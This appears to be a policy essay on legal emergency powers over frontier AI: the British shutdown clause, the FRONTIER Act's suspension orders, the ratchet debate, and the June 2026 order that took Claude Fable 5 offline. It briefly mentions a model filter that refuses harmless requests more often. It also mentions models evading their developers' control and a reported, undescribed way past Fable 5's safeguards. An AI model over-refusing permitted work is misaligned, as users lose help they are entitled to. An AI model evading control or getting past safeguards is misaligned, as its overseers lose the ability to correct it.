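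He wants legislatures to set limits now because of what happened during the Covid-19 pandemic. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely. Pennsylvania's voters capped declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extends them, and Kentucky and Ohio passed limits of their own. All of this came after governors had used the powers, and by then, Frazier writes, the argument had become needlessly partisan. Three of his reforms bear on overreach:

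- **An objective trigger.** A governor should need objective, verifiable findings. Public anxiety would not be enough, and neither would a laboratory's own warning that nobody outside had checked. The finding might come from a technical body independent of the company involved, and concern a specific kind of incident, such as an AI system disrupting the power grid.
- **Ratification by the legislature.** A declaration should lapse within a short period, such as 14 days, unless legislators approve it.
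- **Limits on duration and scope.** Each renewal should take a fresh vote and fresh evidence. The statute should list the tools available for AI incidents, and leave out the most sweeping ones, such as commandeering property or suspending unrelated laws.

The second of these is the easiest to defend, since it doesn't restrict the governor's first two weeks. The objective trigger is harder to defend. Frazier insists that none of his reforms would stop a governor from responding in the first hours of a genuine crisis, but an independent body can't verify much in a few hours, especially when the evidence is on the company's own servers. A legislature could address this by letting the governor act at once and requiring the independent finding before ratification. That would weaken the trigger for two weeks, which seems a reasonable compromise.

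His limit on tools also fails to distinguish disaster relief from powers over companies. If AI agents black out a city, the governor may need to requisition generators and waive hospital licensing rules, just as after a hurricane. There is no reason to withhold those tools because software caused the blackout. A libertarian should worry about the powers a governor might use against the developer, or against other companies that had nothing to do with the incident. A good statute would restrict those powers without limiting disaster relief.

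### The British shutdown clause

Alex Sobel's amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), has a more careful trigger than the American model bill. It requires that the security or operation of a relevant computer network has been compromised, that an AI system that a data centre uses or deploys caused or contributed to the compromise, and that the compromise poses a "catastrophic risk". Such a risk means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security or defence, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

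The minister needs only "reasonable grounds to believe" all this. Chilson would probably dislike the phrase. He complained in Reason that Senate Bill 1047, a 2024 California AI bill, used variations of the word "reasonable" more than thirty times and that the regulator would decide what it meant. The complaint has some force where a regulator has the last word. Otherwise, "reasonable" is a familiar legal term that lets a judge consider whether the minister's grounds were sound, as well as whether the minister was sincere.

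"Large-scale" is the bigger problem, because the clause sets no numerical threshold for it. A failure that closed every hospital in London for a week would surely qualify, but it is unclear whether one that delayed appointments in three counties would. The definition of an AI system is also broad. It covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or similar outputs, which might include an ordinary scheduling program.

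In another respect, the trigger is too narrow to do what its supporters want. The clause requires that a network already be compromised, and it covers only AI systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services. A secret model in training would not by itself meet either condition. Yet Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued in a post on X quoted by Computer Weekly that the power would help if the government had reason to believe that someone was developing superintelligent AI on British soil. ControlAI, which worked with Sobel on the proposal, also points out that the clause defines superintelligence, but the rough definition appears only in a list of dangers on which ministers would have to report every six months.

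A minister could order the shutdown of an AI system or an entire data centre, but the main power includes no milder option, such as cutting off one customer or one capability. A data centre may host a bank's or hospital's records, so closing it could disrupt the essential services that the clause is meant to protect. The text doesn't require the minister to try shutting down the AI system before closing the data centre.

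Operators would have to install shutdown equipment, keep secure channels open to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises, and breaking any of these rules would be an offence. Regulations could also let the minister close premises or turn off systems on a reasonable belief that an operator had committed such an offence or might be about to. Read literally, this would allow a minister to close a data centre because its operator had skipped an exercise, even if there were no problem with any AI system. Sobel presumably had in mind an operator who could not or would not carry out a shutdown, and a small change to the wording would limit the power to that case.

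The safeguards are also weaker than the early coverage suggested. Computer Weekly reported that operators would get as much notice as possible of a proposed shutdown, but the clause guarantees only written notice of the action taken, as soon as is practicable, which may well be after the shutdown. The High Court's power to cancel the minister's requirements or order compensation is also narrower than the coverage suggested. It applies to the enforcement powers, and someone who received an ordinary shutdown direction would presumably have to use judicial review, the general procedure for challenging ministers in court. Parliament would receive a report within seven days, and the minister would have to take reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House, but there would be no vote and no date on which a shutdown lapsed.

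Sobel's clause would put an off switch in every data centre used to train or run AI. An enemy who gained control of its secure channels could shut down many data centres at once instead of attacking them one at a time. The Commons debate of 16 June 2026 suggests this objection, although the MPs were discussing something else. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records one member describing the alarm in Norway and Denmark at discovering that hundreds of buses imported from China had kill switches, which could have disabled whole public transport networks.

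Later regulations could fix these faults by adding numerical thresholds, time limits and a graduated set of milder measures, but Parliament would have to approve the power before it knew those limits. The objection applies to ministers of any party, including those whom the clause's current supporters would never trust.

### The FRONTIER Act's trigger

The emergency power in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) takes up sixteen or so pages and answers many of the questions that the British clause leaves to ministers. Frazier devised his tests for governors, but most of them apply just as well to a cabinet secretary. Here they are set against the bill's Section 8, with his demand for an objective trigger split into its parts:

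| Test | Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Objective measure of harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Pass |
| Objective measure of urgency | A "present or impending" risk, with no probability or period | Fail |
| Independent technical finding | The Commerce Secretary decides, after consulting a subordinate | Fail |
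| Legislature ratifies in about 14 days | Committees receive a copy within 3 days | Fail |
| Fixed expiry | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one | Pass |
| Fresh evidence for renewal | A new finding, based on the facts at that time | Pass |
| Fresh vote for renewal | No vote | Fail |
| Limited list of tools | Suspending or restricting one developer's work on a model, or its deployment or internal use | Pass |

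The measure of harm is the best part of the trigger. The bill also requires that the harm come about in one of three ways: a model gives someone help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; it commits a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight; or it evades the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form. A Secretary could not use Section 8 against a chatbot just for having politics the Secretary disliked or for being blamed for unemployment.

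However, the bill's billion-dollar threshold for catastrophe is far below the threat to civilisation that an AI emergency may bring to mind. In the Commons debate, an MP cited estimates that the previous year's cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover had cost the carmaker and its suppliers between £1.6 billion and £2.1 billion. Much of that was probably lost production, which may not count as damage to property, but a criminal attack on one manufacturer still came within range of the threshold.

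The word "imminent" limits the bill's emergency powers much less than it appears to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of the harms listed above. The risk must therefore be present or impending, but the harm itself may be years away. Suppose a laboratory finds that its new model could help a skilled chemist make a nerve agent, and that the chemist would need two years to do it. The risk exists today, so on a literal reading the Secretary could suspend the model today. The bill also doesn't specify how likely the harm must be, which is much the same gap that Khlaaf and Myers West found in the AI companies' safety cases.

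A judge might still give some weight to the ordinary meaning of "imminent", but the drafters could easily have been clearer. An emergency power exists to bypass normal procedure when that procedure would be too slow, so the obvious test is whether the harm is likely to happen before ordinary regulation could prevent it. Under that test, auditors would handle the case of the chemist with a two-year project, unless the model's release could not be undone.

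The Secretary also has considerable discretion in making the finding. It must be in writing and include the facts and the main reasons. The Secretary has to consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, but appoints that person and may ignore the advice. A technical assessment is compulsory only if the Secretary has already published methods for making one, which gives a Secretary who wants more discretion some reason not to publish any. According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan, a licensed verification organisation that considers a model an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. But only the very largest developers would have to retain such an organisation, and the Secretary may issue an order without a referral. Requiring a technical assessment before every final order would do much to meet Frazier's test, with little delay, since the provisional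 order would already be in force.

### The FRONTIER Act's tools

Section 8 does much better at limiting the Secretary's powers. The Secretary can restrict a model for certain users, purposes or channels of access, or allow it to run only with specified safeguards. The section does not authorize the Secretary to seize hardware, commandeer buildings or suspend other laws, and the power does not cover the whole industry. A company that breaks an order faces a penalty of up to $10 million a day for each violation, and anyone who does so wilfully may go to prison for up to ten years. These penalties are heavy, but they do not expand what the Secretary can order.

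The FRONTIER Act does not require the Secretary to choose the mildest measure that would work. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is better here because it calls for action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. It also applies only after an incident has occurred, which makes its trigger easier to verify but rules out prevention. The FRONTIER Act's rules for ending an order are a partial substitute for a proportionality requirement. The Secretary must lift any part of an order that is no longer needed to prevent an imminent catastrophic risk, and must respond within 14 days when a developer asks for this. A developer could therefore argue that restricting one capability would have been enough, but only after losing the whole model.

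Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers fine-tuned and compressed versions of the model, and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs. Without this rule, a company could evade an order by making a trivial change to the model and renaming it. But the rule could be too broad, since it would also cover a harmless model, such as a small customer-service model trained on the suspended model's answers, unless the Secretary thought to exempt it.

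### One order, day by day

The bill's time limits are easy to misread, because a provisional order and a final order have separate clocks. Imagine that the FRONTIER Act has become law and that the Secretary serves a provisional order on a developer on 1 March 2027, having decided that the danger leaves no time for advance notice. If the developer uses all the time it has to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary uses all the time allowed to decide, the order would run like this:

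| Date | Day | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 0 | The provisional order takes effect |
| 4 March | 3 | Last day for the Secretary to send Congress a copy |
| 11 March | 10 | The developer asks for a hearing, on the last permitted day |
| 10 April | 40 | Last day for the Secretary to decide after the hearing |
| 12 April | 42 | The Secretary issues a final order, and the developer can now go to court |
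| 11 July | 132 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it |
| 9 October | 222 | A first renewal, at its full length, lapses |

The provisional order ends when the final order begins, and the final order's 90 days run from the date it is issued. A suspension that headlines describe as a "90-day order" could therefore keep a model offline for close to 135 days before the Secretary had to make a second formal finding.

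The Secretary also faces deadlines. The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional order is in force, and in this example the provisional order would lapse on 15 April. A Secretary who took until 10 April to decide would have less than a week to issue the final order. After that, the Secretary could issue a second provisional order against the same activity only if the facts were materially different. Neither the 2024 model bill, as its readers described it, nor the British clause has a comparable constraint.

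If the developer does not ask for a hearing, the final order can come as early as 12 March, and would then lapse on 10 June. Asking for a hearing might therefore lengthen the suspension and delay the developer's chance to be heard in court. Asking is probably still worthwhile, because the hearing is the only stage at which the government has to prove its case.

### Judges and legislators

At the hearing, the Secretary must hand over the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. However, the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary has chosen, weighs that evidence. In court, the Secretary no longer bears the burden of proof, and a judge may overturn a final order only if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. This is the usual, deferential standard for reviewing the decisions of American agencies. A judge who thought the Secretary had reasoned sensibly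 from the evidence but was probably mistaken would have to leave the order in place. The order also stays in force during the court case unless the judge suspends it.

The U.S. House of Representatives text bars courts from reviewing a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, except for claims that the power itself is unconstitutional, for instance as a prior restraint on speech. If the Secretary lets a provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, no court may examine whether the facts justified it. A Secretary who only wanted to spoil a company's product launch could keep the model offline for up to 45 days and then let the order lapse.

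Supporters of the bill want this rule because a judge with no technical training might lift an order against a dangerous model in the first week, before the government had assembled its evidence, and nobody could undo the damage. But the rule also protects orders that the Secretary never intends to defend. Congress could bar judicial review for only the first two weeks, or at least let developers sue over provisional orders that have lapsed. The second change would not end any order early, but a Secretary who abused the power might have to answer for it.

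Congress does not have to vote at any stage. On Frazier's timetable, the order of 1 March would lapse on 15 March unless legislators had approved it. Under Section 8, a few committees would by then have had a copy for eleven days. Congress could pass a new law to end the suspension, but the president, for whom the Secretary works, could veto it.

A vote within 14 days seems too early for an order under Section 8. Frazier had in mind a governor's declaration, which can affect everyone in a state, whereas a Section 8 order concerns one company and depends on technical evidence, some of it secret. Legislators are poorly placed to judge that evidence in two weeks, and the company's rivals would be lobbying them throughout. A justified order would also lapse if Congress failed to vote merely because it was distracted. A vote makes more sense at the first renewal. By 11 July the emergency would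 have lasted more than four months, long enough for ordinary lawmaking to start, and the bill sets no limit on the number of renewals.

None of Frazier's tests would capture the bill's rule that Section 8 is the only federal route to such a restriction. The rule binds even the president, and a developer could sue over any attempt to get around it, which would stop officials from looking for a vaguer power in an older statute. But the rule applies only when an official relies in substantial part on imminent catastrophe, so it would not cover one who cited export controls instead.

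A governor who took over a data centre under a statute written for floods would apparently not be breaking the FRONTIER Act, because the rule binds only the federal government. Another section of the bill overrides some state laws, but it covers only transparency, audits and incident reports, and it exempts laws of general application.

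## Whether temporary powers become permanent

Under the FRONTIER Act, a final suspension order would lapse after 90 days, but the Secretary could renew it any number of times. Critics of emergency powers generally expect officials to keep renewing such orders. They argue that government powers grow in a crisis and do not fully shrink back afterwards, a pattern they call the ratchet effect.

### The ratchet argument

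The economic historian Robert Higgs set out the classic version in "Crisis and Leviathan", a 1987 book about how the US government grew through two world wars and the Great Depression. In outline:

1. In a crisis the public wants the government to act at once, so officials gain powers that they could not get in normal times.
2. Once the crisis is over, the officials who use the powers defend them, and so do the people who profit from them.
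3. By then the public has grown used to the powers and finds them less alarming.
4. So the powers do not return to their old level.

Higgs accepted that governments give up much of their expansion after a crisis. Much of the wartime expansion ended with the wars, as the economics encyclopedia Econlib notes, but some of it stayed, such as New York City's rent controls, which date from the Second World War. He claimed that government remains larger than it would have been had it kept growing at its pre-crisis rate. This comparison is sensible, but it makes the theory hard to test because nobody can observe how a country would have developed without the war.

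He thought the second premise was true but that it explained too little. Self-interested officials might keep an agency open, but they could not make judges read the Constitution differently. So he put more weight on the third premise. People who live under wartime controls see that the government still holds elections and leaves the newspapers alone, and they stop believing those who warned of tyranny.

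Higgs also thought that governments in a crisis prefer measures whose costs are hard to see, because people protest less about costs they haven't noticed. For example, a government that drafts soldiers can pay them less than volunteers would demand, and the difference never appears in the budget.

An AI shutdown power would soon have defenders of the kind Higgs described. The Commerce Department would need staff to run it, outside firms would earn fees for testing models, and a suspended company's rivals would pick up its customers. But defenders do not guarantee that a power becomes permanent, and the best-documented American emergencies have had varied outcomes.

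### How long American emergencies last

Congress has already tried once to end old emergencies. In 1973 a Senate committee found four still in force, including one Franklin Roosevelt declared over the banks in 1933, according to Little's History.com article. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended all four and required presidents to announce new declarations publicly. Each new declaration expires after a year by default. The powers a president can then use come from other laws rather than the Act, as The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* explains.

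Presidents had declared 91 emergencies under the Act by June 2026, according to *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, a table kept by the Brennan Center, a legal institute in New York. Chachko's *Learning Resources and the New Emergency Law* counts 54 still active, up from 30 in 2013. About two dozen of them are more than ten years old. President Carter declared the oldest on 14 November 1979, during the Iranian hostage crisis, and President Trump renewed it in November 2025, when it was almost 46 years old.

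A second Iranian emergency dates from 1995. President Trump renewed it too, calling Iran's conduct an "unusual and extraordinary threat" in a notice in the Federal Register (2026). That description is hard to reconcile with 31 years of renewals. The Brennan Center notes that this emergency technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal came late, and then continued as before.

These figures support the ratchet less than they seem to, because most of the emergencies in force are sanctions on foreign governments, companies and individuals. The Congressional Research Service's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* found that emergencies of this type often last nearly a decade. A president who keeps a foreign general's bank account frozen faces little opposition at home, so the length of these emergencies is weaker evidence about whether a president could keep an American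 company's main product offline.

More than a third of the 91 emergencies have also ended. A selection from the Brennan Center's table shows how differently they have fared:

| Subject of the emergency | Declared | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | September 1985 | The president ended it in July 1991 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | November 1994 | The president renewed it in November 2025 |
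| Stabilisation of Iraq | May 2003 | Its main provisions ended in 2014, but the president renewed it in May 2026 |
| H1N1 influenza | October 2009 | No president renewed it |
| Malicious cyber activity | April 2015 | The president renewed it in March 2026 |
| Covid-19 | March 2020 | Congress ended it in April 2023 |

The emergencies that ended mostly concerned an event or a particular government. South Africa began to dismantle apartheid, and the influenza pandemic passed. Those that persist often concern a continuing danger, such as the spread of weapons or computer crime. The Iraq emergency is an exception, and probably the best example of inertia in the table, because it has continued for twelve years after its main provisions ended.

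A president has already used the cyber emergency for AI policy. President Obama declared it to block the property of malicious hackers, and President Biden amended it in his 2023 order on AI. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 but kept the emergency, so a later president could use it for AI policy again.

Presidents have also begun to declare emergencies over domestic issues. Chachko, who teaches law at Berkeley, counts sixteen declarations in the past fifteen years that dealt with wholly or partly domestic matters such as immigration and supply chains, thirteen of them in the past five. In *One Emergency After Another*, Diamond (2026) found that President Trump issued roughly as many emergency orders in the first year of his second term as any recent predecessor did in four or eight years, excluding orders that relied on the main sanctions statute. Diamond's count is rough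 because it comes from searching presidential orders and proclamations for the word "emergency", but the difference is too large for the method to explain.

Diamond's main example is the national energy emergency of January 2025. President Trump declared that the country produced too little energy, and agencies then used the declaration to keep coal plants open and cut back environmental reviews. Meanwhile, the administration was trying to block wind power. A year later, the president extended the emergency without further explanation. Someone who fears that a future president would use an AI emergency to favour one kind of company over another could reasonably cite this case.

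### What other countries' experience adds

In "Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers" (2022), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt scored many countries' constitutions by how much they favour the executive in an emergency, then compared deaths from natural disasters, allowing for how severe each disaster was. They found that more people died where the constitution gave the executive more advantages, though one would expect a government with more power to save more lives. They thought the most plausible explanation was that governments use disasters as a pretext for gaining power.

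The 2020 article "When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?" found that terrorist attacks made governments more likely to declare an emergency, and that repression generally increased after a declaration. Governments were less likely to declare emergencies in election years, perhaps because voters dislike them.

These are correlations between countries that differ in many other ways. A country whose constitution gives its president sweeping powers may also have poor hospitals or corrupt builders, and statistical controls only partly account for such differences. Repression might have risen after a terrorist attack even without a declaration. More importantly for the ratchet, the studies measure how governments use emergency powers, not whether they later give them up. A government can abuse a power for three weeks and then surrender it, or keep one for decades and use it well. The studies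 do support Goitein's (2025) warning in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* that leaders who want to rule by decree may find it irresistible to exploit or invent crises.

### The case against the ratchet

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued in a 2003 article, "Accommodating Emergencies", and a 2007 book, "Terror in the Balance", that the ratchet is poorly supported. They were concerned mainly with civil liberties. Americans have much stronger legal protection for speech and for criminal defendants than they had in 1900. If every emergency had left them a little less free, they should have hardly any freedom left after two centuries of wars and panics. Posner and Vermeule also object that believers in the ratchet rarely explain why it should turn only one way, since the inertia that preserves an emergency law after a war should also preserve the ordinary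 laws that came before it.

Courts and legislatures have restored limits on emergency powers. In 1866, a year after the Civil War ended, the Supreme Court ruled that the army could not try civilians where the ordinary courts were open. More recently, as Chachko describes, the Court struck down a national ban on evictions, a vaccine mandate for large employers and the cancellation of student debts, all of which the Biden administration had based on emergency powers. In February 2026 it ruled that President Trump could not use the main sanctions statute to impose tariffs, and the customs service expects to refund about $166 billion.

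Higgs and his critics can both be largely right, since Higgs was mostly writing about government control of the economy. After the First World War, judges gradually gave more protection to speech, but federal taxes never fell back to their pre-war level. A court could treat an AI shutdown order as a restriction on speech, which it would probably scrutinise closely, or as a restriction on a product, in which case it would be more likely to defer.

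The Court struck down the tariffs, but a month later, in March 2026, the president renewed the trade emergency on which many of them had rested. Diamond writes that judges often treat the declaration itself as a political question they should not decide, so they can stop a particular use of an emergency but seldom end the emergency. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers* (2026) adds that a president has little to lose by declaring an emergency, because a declaration takes effect immediately and courts move slowly. If a company took eight months to win its case against an AI order, its customers might already have left.

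### The pandemic as a test

Covid-19 ought to be a good test of the ratchet, because all fifty governors used sweeping emergency powers at about the same time. The Michigan ruling and Pennsylvania's 21-day cap, which Frazier cited as models for AI, were part of a much wider reaction. Schwab, in *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers*, counts sixteen states, with about 43 percent of the US population, that moved some emergency powers away from their governors. Fifteen did so by changing the law, and Michigan through its courts. Some of the new limits end a declaration after as little as ten days unless the legislature extends it. Others forbid particular measures, such as closing businesses or restricting religious services.

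Schwab, a former general counsel of Pennsylvania, thinks these states overcorrected. He asks the reader to imagine tornadoes that flatten several towns in Kentucky and breach a dam. The governor's orders now expire after thirty days unless a part-time legislature returns to extend them, and federal aid depends in practice on an active state declaration. If legislators don't return or can't agree, the recovery stalls. He would rather have the legislature meet automatically in an emergency, receive fuller reports and be able to change one order without ending the whole declaration.

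Schwab's alternatives are sensible, and the automatic session would suit an AI emergency well because it convenes legislators without making the response depend on their agreement. His evidence of harm is weaker, since the Kentucky story is hypothetical and he leaves it to later research to establish whether the new limits have made responses worse. He also blames legislatures that represent a minority of voters in some states, but Pennsylvania's voters approved the cap in a statewide vote. In most of the fifteen states, including Florida, Texas and New York, the governor's own party controlled the legislature, so partisan opposition alone does not explain the reaction.

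This reversal refutes the claim that emergency powers never shrink, since governors in these states now have less authority than they had in 2019. But defenders of the ratchet argument can answer that the Michigan law stood for 75 years before a court struck it down, and that the case arose only because of a pandemic. They can also point to the National Emergencies Act, which Congress passed to end permanent emergencies and under which presidents have since declared more than fifty emergencies.

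Higgs's point about hidden costs helps to explain the difference. Everyone could see a closed restaurant or an empty church, and people who objected knew whom to blame, whereas few Americans notice sanctions on officials in Belarus. If that is right, a minister who suspended a popular chatbot would immediately face pressure from millions of users, and the suspension would probably not last long without good evidence. People would be far slower to object to a rule that stopped a company from training its next model, because they would not miss a product that never existed. They would also be slower to object to permanent monitoring of data centres.

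It also matters whether anyone can end an emergency without the executive's consent. Pennsylvania's legislators could not override the governor's vetoes, so they put a constitutional amendment to the voters. Members of Congress cannot bypass a president this way. Under the 1976 Act, a vote of both chambers was originally enough to end an emergency, but in 1983 the Supreme Court held that such votes were invalid without the president's signature. Congress has since needed two-thirds of each chamber to overcome a veto. It has often tried, with support from both parties, according to 2023 testimony from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. Congress was able to end the Covid-19 emergency by a vote only because President Biden agreed to sign the resolution.

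The obvious fix is to reverse the default, so that an emergency ends unless Congress votes to continue it. The ARTICLE ONE Act would have required congressional approval after 30 days. It cleared its House and Senate committees in December 2024 with a single vote against, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, but expired when that Congress ended. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Article One Act* (2026), dated 8 June, revives the attempt.

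### Emergency powers for good

Some scholars think the fear of lasting change is overdone because some of the changes are improvements. In "Emergency Powers for Good", Elena Chachko and Katerina Linos concede that governments often abuse emergency powers, but argue that an emergency is sometimes the only practical way to break a deadlock and pass long-overdue reforms. Their examples come largely from the European Union, which used emergency powers to roughly double its budget, invest in digital technology and speed up its work on climate change.

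Chachko and Linos require a severe crisis, a formal declaration, a clear procedure with time limits, and a ban on discrimination. The usual test also asks whether a measure is necessary and proportionate to the crisis. They replace this with broad consensus, meaning that the opposition, or its key members, actively support the measure when the government introduces it.

Applied to AI, their argument would be roughly that legislators have failed for years to agree on rules for the most capable models, so a government should use the brief period of agreement after a serious incident to set up the safety regime the country needed anyway. Many people who want such a regime may find this tempting.

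Schmidt and Kimbrell, in *Unlawful Actions for Good*, reply that the consensus may not be real. Frightened people support measures they would normally distrust, and opponents keep quiet for fear of seeming disloyal. The reforms remain after the fear passes. Schmidt and Kimbrell also think the test is too flexible. Chachko and Linos count the 2008 rescue of American carmakers as a case of consensus because President Bush and the leading Democrats backed it. Yet the Senate had just voted down a bill for that purpose, and many Republicans opposed the rescue. President Trump's border wall fails the test, though Congress had refused to fund that as well.

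Schmidt and Kimbrell work for a campaign to restrict emergency powers, and they present the opposing case in its least attractive form. But their best point is a good one, that a government with broad and lasting support for a reform can pass it as a law. Chachko and Linos might answer that governments have to act quickly because the support does not last. But a permanent AI regime that could pass only during a panic would be a poor foundation for policy, because the next government would have strong reasons to dismantle it. Congress can also legislate quickly when it wants to, and an emergency order would need only to restrain the dangerous model in the meantime, which it could do.

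In later work on the courts, Chachko proposes that judges presume against reading a new power into a broad emergency statute if a narrower law already governs the subject. Under that presumption, if Congress passed a specific law on dangerous AI models, a president would find it harder to evade its limits by declaring a general emergency. Opponents of emergency rule therefore have a reason to support a carefully limited AI statute.

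### When an AI emergency would end

Some AI emergencies would end about as clearly as a flood, which is over when the water goes down. If AI agents broke into hospital computers, the emergency would be over once engineers had removed the agents and restored the systems. The AI Kill Switch Act, which applies only after an incident, would mostly deal with cases like this.

A dangerous capability is different because it does not go away. Suppose the Secretary suspends a model in March 2027 because it can find and exploit security holes faster than anyone can fix them. A year later the model can still do this, and other companies, some perhaps abroad, have probably trained models that can too. The Secretary has to make a fresh finding at each renewal, but that would be easy, since the facts that justified the first order would still be true.

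Emergency powers over frontier AI could become permanent even without the conditions Higgs's argument relied on, which were officials with something to protect and a public that had stopped paying attention. An honest Secretary who wanted to be rid of the power might still conclude every 90 days that the risk had not passed. The closest parallels in the Brennan Center's table are the emergencies over weapons of mass destruction and malicious cyber activity, which also concern things that people have learned to do. Presidents have renewed both every year.

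New models would make emergency powers harder to end. According to the Independent Institute, Christopher Coyne and Abigail Hall describe a "nuclear ratchet" in a symposium on Higgs's work. The American nuclear weapons programme began in response to Nazi Germany and grew in response to the Soviet Union, so that one crisis compounded another. AI developers release stronger models every few months, and each could bring a new danger before officials had dealt with the previous one.

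Supporters of emergency powers can reply that none of this is abuse, because the government ought to keep the means of dealing with a danger for as long as it lasts. It should, but a danger that lasts for years leaves plenty of time for legislation. Governments sometimes use an emergency declaration in place of a missing law. Between 1983 and 2001 presidents declared six national emergencies to keep export-control regulations in force after the underlying statute had lapsed, and President Trump renewed the latest in August 2025.

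Drafters can avoid this by deciding at the outset what would end an order. An emergency over "AI", like the one Senator Sanders described in his December speech, has no natural end, but an order against one model can have several. It could lapse once independent testers have failed to get past the model's new safeguards, or once the owners of vulnerable systems have had a fixed period, perhaps six months, to repair them. It should also lapse if comparable models become freely available elsewhere, unless the Secretary can show that keeping this one offline still protects somebody.

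## The order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

The US government has already forced a frontier model off the market once. In June 2026, the commerce secretary did so under export law, without any of the proposed AI statutes. Opponents of emergency powers cite the episode, as do people who want Congress to enact them.

### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, to defend computer systems. A week before the launch, President Trump had issued an executive order that told agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for companies to share new models with the government before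 release.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordering it not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence. Lutnick also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which relied on a copy that Bloomberg News had seen. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees.

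Lutnick's order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone worldwide. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* recounts that they were offline by midnight. Americans lost access too, and no official had to defend a decision to cut them off.

Amazon researchers had reported a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the report had reached the government. The two sides disagree about how serious the problem was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the account of David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. Sacks said that the flaw was grave, that the government had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that it turned to export controls reluctantly, as a last resort, after the company refused.

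Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases. It said its later tests confirmed that weaker models already on the market could produce the same results. Both the government and Anthropic are interested parties, and outsiders can't easily tell whose account is right.

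The Commerce Department lifted the order in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that talks with the company had "yielded significant progress" and that it had agreed to work with the government on standards for releasing the models. On 30 June the department lifted the remaining controls, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

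By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported method more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses harmless requests more often. It had also promised the government dedicated staff, a share of its computing power and earlier access to future models. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

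The controls lasted eighteen days, so the order is a poor example of an emergency power that never ends. Anthropic's promises, however, have no end date. Some continued work it was already doing with the government, but it is hard to know how many it would have made if its main product had still been on sale.

### What the government never published

The text of the order is public only because somebody leaked it or passed it on. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter on 16 June. The Commerce Department does not appear to have published the technical assessment behind the letter, its reasons for treating Anthropic's models differently from others, or the standard a company must meet to have such an order lifted.

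On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, sent the Commerce Department twelve questions. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) included questions about whether other public models had the same capability, whether the department had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily, and who would decide when access could resume. The members requested a response by 26 June, but no public reply has surfaced.

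In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government had assessed the risks itself, S&P Global (2026) reported. He confirmed that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and said the law did not require them to.

When members asked who had assessed the model, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the same department. Anthropic says the center's researchers tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true, because a very dangerous model might still pose too much risk even with strong safeguards. The assessment would show whether the government reasoned this way.

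The secrecy comes partly from the type of order Lutnick used, an "is informed" letter, in which the department privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the department has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Secrecy does little harm in those cases, since few people besides the seller and the buyer need to know. It is much harder to justify when the order removes a product that, by Anthropic's count, hundreds of millions of people could use.

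A government has good reason to keep an unfixed flaw secret. But publishing the legal grounds for the order and the conditions for lifting it would have told other developers what to avoid without helping an attacker.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

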